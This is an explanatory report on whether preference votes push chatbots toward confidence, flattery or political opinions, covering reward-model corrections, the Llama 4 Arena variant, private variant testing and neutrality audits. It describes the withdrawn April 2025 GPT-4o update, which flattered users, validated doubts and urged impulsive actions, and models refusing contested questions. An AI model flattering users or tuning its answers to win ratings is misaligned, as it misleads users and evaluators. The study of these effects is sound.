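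Fein and colleagues edited the reward models more directly. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers to find a direction in that activity that corresponds to hedging, then removed this direction before the model produced its score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

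They used a similar method to make reward models favor high stated confidence only when an answer was correct, with less consistent results. At full strength, the edit roughly doubled the correlation between favored confidence and correctness in one model, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker edit avoided that drop. The method failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

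Huang and colleagues modified DPO to cap how much more likely the chosen answer can become relative to the rejected one, with a lower cap when the original model was unsure. When a pair has only one verdict, as most do, ordinary DPO always gains a little by widening that gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral 7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the capped version, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, so the cap matters mainly in long training runs.

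Telling a trained chatbot to be more careful worked less well. When Huang and colleagues instructed Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by 5.6%, but it kept only 65% of its correct answers because it became evasive. Training can also make models underconfident. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used DPO to match models' stated confidence to their internal probabilities. This happened to two of the three models, one of which gave confidence ratings of 40% to 50% on most questions. The third model hardly changed.

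People might still vote against a better-calibrated chatbot because it admits doubt. Leng and colleagues found that their corrections lowered scores little, if at all, on two tests of general chat ability. On one of them, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 out of 10 after ordinary RLHF, 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the corrected formula. But AI judges score those tests, and the chatbot doesn't have to say how sure it is. A better test of whether voters accept the correction would be a blind comparison in which people choose between the ordinary and corrected chatbots on questions that neither can answer reliably.

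## Whether developers have followed the votes

There is good evidence that companies have tuned chatbots to please the people who rate them, but nobody has shown that votes made a released chatbot more opinionated. Companies also have reasons to resist those ratings, especially on politics, where the US government demands neutrality and some of their own rules require it.

### Llama 4 on Arena

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Around the same time, a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental was competing on Arena, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*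 (2025) describes the answers in those battles as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site didn't specifically forbid customized entries, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the results didn't apply to the version they could download. Meta said it was trying out different versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

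Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts from the published battles and had an AI judge compare its answers with the Arena version's on 40 traits. They used the same strength score as in their analysis of votes. A strength of 0.97 for length means the Arena version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs.

The table shows these scores alongside win rates from Arena votes cast in the summer of 2024, months before Llama 4 came out. As before, the win rates leave out pairs in which the judge saw no difference.

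| Trait | Win rate on Arena in 2024 of the answer with more of it | Arena version of Maverick compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58% | +0.97 |
| Bold and italics | 57% | +0.96 |
| Enthusiasm | 59% | +0.95 |
| Words like "I" and "you" | 49% | +0.94 |
| Compliments on the user's question | 57% | +0.92 |
| Friendliness | 53% | +0.92 |
| Avoidant tone | 17% | −0.07 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 41% | −0.03 |
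| Refusing to answer | 13% | −0.02 |

Voters had only mildly preferred enthusiastic answers, but the Arena version gave the more enthusiastic answer in at least 95% of pairs. One would expect this if Meta trained it on votes or something similar, because training can turn a small preference into a trait of nearly every answer. The Arena version also used "I" and "you" more, although voters hadn't rewarded those words at all. This may simply be because it was chattier.

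The traits most relevant to neutrality barely changed, with the Arena version slightly less avoidant and slightly less likely to refuse. Refusals do very badly on Arena, but the public version probably refused so rarely that Meta had little to gain by reducing them further. Confidence wasn't among the ten traits that increased most, and none of the 40 traits measures whether an answer takes a side. The Llama case is strong evidence that a company tuned a chatbot's style for votes, but not that the chatbot became more politically opinionated.

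### Choosing among private variants

A company can also follow the votes without training on them, by testing many versions and releasing the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found ten unreleased models from Google and 27 from Meta in Arena battles between January and March 2025. All 27 appeared in the month before Llama 4 came out. Arena's separate ranking for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. Companies saw the scores privately and didn't have to publish them.

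Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and their main complaint was that private testing is unfair. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

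Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that picks its best score is exploiting that noise. The second gap was 38 points. If the published margins are the usual 95% ones, that is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

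The two sides also disagreed about how much luck can raise a score when a developer tests several variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

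A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 decisive votes between well-matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the top score among 50 equally good models will be too high by about 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. Counting some votes as ties would bring this closer to 11.

But only real differences between variants, not luck, can push a chatbot's behavior in a particular direction. If the scores of 27 variants follow a bell curve, the best variant will score about two standard deviations above the average. If assertiveness has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the winning variant will also be about 0.6 standard deviations more assertive than average (0.3 × 2), even if nobody was trying to make the model more assertive.

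Arena and its critics largely agree that developers follow the votes, despite their dispute over private testing. Arena defends the practice because it "helps providers identify their best models", meaning the models voters prefer. Neither side reports how the variants that companies kept differed from those they dropped, so outsiders can't tell whether the winners were more confident or more opinionated.

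Companies get data from Arena as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. They also trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The experiment does show that a model can learn a good deal about which answers do well on Arena-style prompts.

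Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, a company that shows a model on the site just before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. Arena also treats scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release.

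That should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but companies may still test several variants and release the most popular. They may also choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and could use it to request a style that voters like without changing the model itself.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Most people never used the experimental Llama 4 entry. But a few weeks later, OpenAI gave its ordinary ChatGPT users a model that user feedback had helped to make sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

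OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's rules and whether users like it. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Giving user feedback more weight in training can teach a chatbot to flatter, even if users' taste for flattery stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward signal but 2 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

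User preferences also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' response.

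OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company said the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that launching the update was "the wrong call".

The ChatGPT case is better evidence than the Llama case that user approval can change a widely used chatbot, because OpenAI identified user feedback as a likely cause. It is weaker evidence about blind pairwise comparisons, because users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down see one answer and know that it comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the side-by-side choices when deciding whether to release the update, but it doesn't say that it trained the update on them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

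The case shows sycophancy, which isn't the same as having political opinions. A sycophantic chatbot might tell one user that the death penalty is barbaric and another that it is just. Someone who asked a neutral question without revealing a view might see no change. OpenAI's account doesn't mention testing the update on political questions.

OpenAI also concluded that it should not always follow the votes. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and block a launch over a model's behavior even when users like the model.

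### Pressure to stay neutral

Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI, and that companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to keep its chatbot neutral on politics even if users would vote for a more opinionated one. Many companies sell the same models to the government and the public, so the requirement may affect ordinary users too.

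OpenAI's Model Spec still makes objectivity the default. The company's 2025 test of political bias marks a chatbot down for presenting political opinions as its own, and also for declining to discuss politics without a good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias on this test than its earlier models. The score combines several faults, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the models took sides less often.

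Anthropic tests whether a model treats both sides of an issue equally. The model receives matched requests for each side, and an AI judge decides whether it helped one side more than the other. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted version, in which a model passes if it helps both sides equally or declines both equally. A chatbot could pass this test and still give its own opinion whenever asked, because the requests are for arguments and not for the model's view.

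xAI has used a system prompt. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote a 2025 instruction that covers subjective political questions in which the user demands a certain format or a partisan reply. It allows Grok to ignore the demand and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Khetan and Khetan present this as an example of how companies keep models from answering overtly political questions, but the wording doesn't tell Grok to refuse. A non-partisan viewpoint may still be a viewpoint. Someone who demands a yes or no on the death penalty could get a balanced answer under this instruction, or an opinion that belongs to neither party.

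Meta also has a neutrality test. Stray and colleagues criticize Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing too little about how their tests work. They also object that the companies test only for a liberal or conservative slant, don't ask people what they think of the answers, and don't define words like "balance" and "bias" precisely. These complaints are reasonable, because a company that tunes its chatbot to satisfy an AI judge may end up with answers that the judge rates as neutral but voters don't. In the ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, the ordinary answers of every model except Grok still pleased liberals more than conservatives.

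### How often chatbots take a side

Independent researchers have tested how chatbots respond to contested questions, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers ask them. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected 107 disputed issues from Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from abortion to whether golf is a sport. They asked nine models to choose between two positions and repeated each question several times. In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs (38.6%), the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time.

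The prompts demanded a choice, so this result shows that models often lean firmly one way when they have to pick, not that they volunteer opinions when someone asks an open question. Many of the issues also aren't political, and most people wouldn't worry about a model firmly holding that golf is a sport.

Claude Opus 4 refused to choose 38% of the time on legal abortion, 69% on sanctuary cities and 83% on gun control. Refusals became much rarer when Triedman and Shmatikov added written arguments to the prompt, even when the arguments were evenly balanced. Chatbots that search the web read similar arguments before they answer, so a test without web search may overstate how often they decline in practice. The arguments also changed which side the models took. A chatbot's opinion on a disputed question may therefore come partly from its search results.

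Khetan and Khetan tested whether models take firmer positions within a story than when asked directly. They wrote 20 four-stage scenarios, including one in which a city becomes a sanctuary for immigrants. AI judges rated how strongly each answer committed to a position, from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a commitment to act. Eight models averaged 3.08 on direct questions and 4.47 during the stories. The average peaked at 4.75 in the third stage, when a deadline was approaching and the models were asked what was non-negotiable.

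The direct questions asked for the model's views and the stories pushed it to decide, so neither score shows how opinionated chatbots are in ordinary use. The difference between the scores is still informative, because a company might check that its chatbot stays neutral when asked about immigration and miss that it takes a firm position when a user describes arguing with a neighbor about it.

Amayuelas and colleagues ran a larger and more recent audit. They asked 11 models for about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, some arguing for a position, some arguing against it and some neutral. The models refused only 790 times, or about 1%. This rate isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4's refusals on gun control and doesn't show that chatbots have become bolder, because writing one side's case on request is a different task from choosing a side. A chatbot can write the case without expressing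 an opinion.

The study also used the Anthropic-style test on 12,318 pairs of passages, and the judge found uneven treatment in 14.5% of them. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even, and all 11 models favored the same side. The overall rate depends a good deal on the judge. When three AI judges graded the same pairs, they rated between about 86% and 97% of them as even. The judges agreed much more on which topics were treated unevenly and which side the models favored.

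The 11 models came from nine developers in five countries, so a slant they share probably has a common cause. Possible causes include similar training text and similar tastes among the people who rate answers, but the audit can't distinguish between them.

Comparing a test from 2025 with a different test from 2026 can't show whether chatbots changed in between, because the wording of the prompts affects the results too much. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic, and most of that came from differences in how the researchers had worded the request.

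### The same prompts, newer models

Findeis and colleagues avoided that problem by giving the same 500 prompts to successive models from three companies. An AI judge compared each answer with one from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update. They repeated the comparison with a judge from another company. The table gives the strength scores for confidence. A positive score means the model sounded more confident than GPT-4o.

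| Model | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.27 |

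By both judges' ratings, Claude models became more confident overall. For the other two companies, the ratings differ even on the direction of change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models became less confident by the Gemini judge's ratings and much more confident by the Claude judge's. These numbers don't show a reliable industry-wide trend.

The increase for Claude is also hard to interpret. The last model in the series is from Anthropic's larger Opus line and the others are from its Sonnet line, so part of the change may come from that difference. Both judges also rated the later Claude models as more factually correct, and greater accuracy would justify a more confident tone. Refusals hardly changed, with both judges giving refusal a strength between −0.02 and 0.02 for every model in the table.

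Some of the clearest changes went against what Arena voters had rewarded. Voters tended to choose the longer answer, but GPT-5.1 Chat gave a shorter answer than GPT-4o in at least 85% of pairs, according to both judges. It also used much less bold and italic text. Google kept its models' answers long and heavily formatted. If all three companies had simply followed the same votes, their models should have become more alike in these ways.

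Flattery shows a similar departure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question far more than GPT-4o did. The strength of this trait was about 0.5 with both judges, but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have cut back on flattery because of the 2025 backlash against sycophancy, but the comparison doesn't show the reason.

These results are a limited guide to political opinions. The prompts came from general Arena conversations, and the comparison stops at Gemini 3.1, a generation behind the Gemini 4 models that led Arena in November 2026. A chatbot could have become much more willing to give its view on abortion without the change showing up in any of the 40 traits.

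### Separating votes from everything else

Even a clear rise in opinionated answers wouldn't show that votes had caused it. Between releases, a company may change the underlying model, the training text, the reward signals, its written rules and the system prompt. It may also be responding to the government or to bad publicity. None of the audits separates the effect of votes from these other influences.

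An experiment could test whether training on votes changes how often a model takes sides. Researchers would train two copies of one model on Arena battles covering many subjects, one on the answers voters preferred and the other on answers picked at random from the same pairs. Both copies would see the same prompts and the same mix of competing models, so any consistent difference between them would come from the votes. The researchers would then ask both copies open questions about issues like the death penalty, and count how often each took a side, gave a balanced answer or refused.

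Singh and colleagues did part of this when they varied the amount of Arena data in a model's training. But they compared Arena data with other data, not preferred answers with random ones. They measured the models' benchmark performance and didn't test whether the models had become more opinionated.
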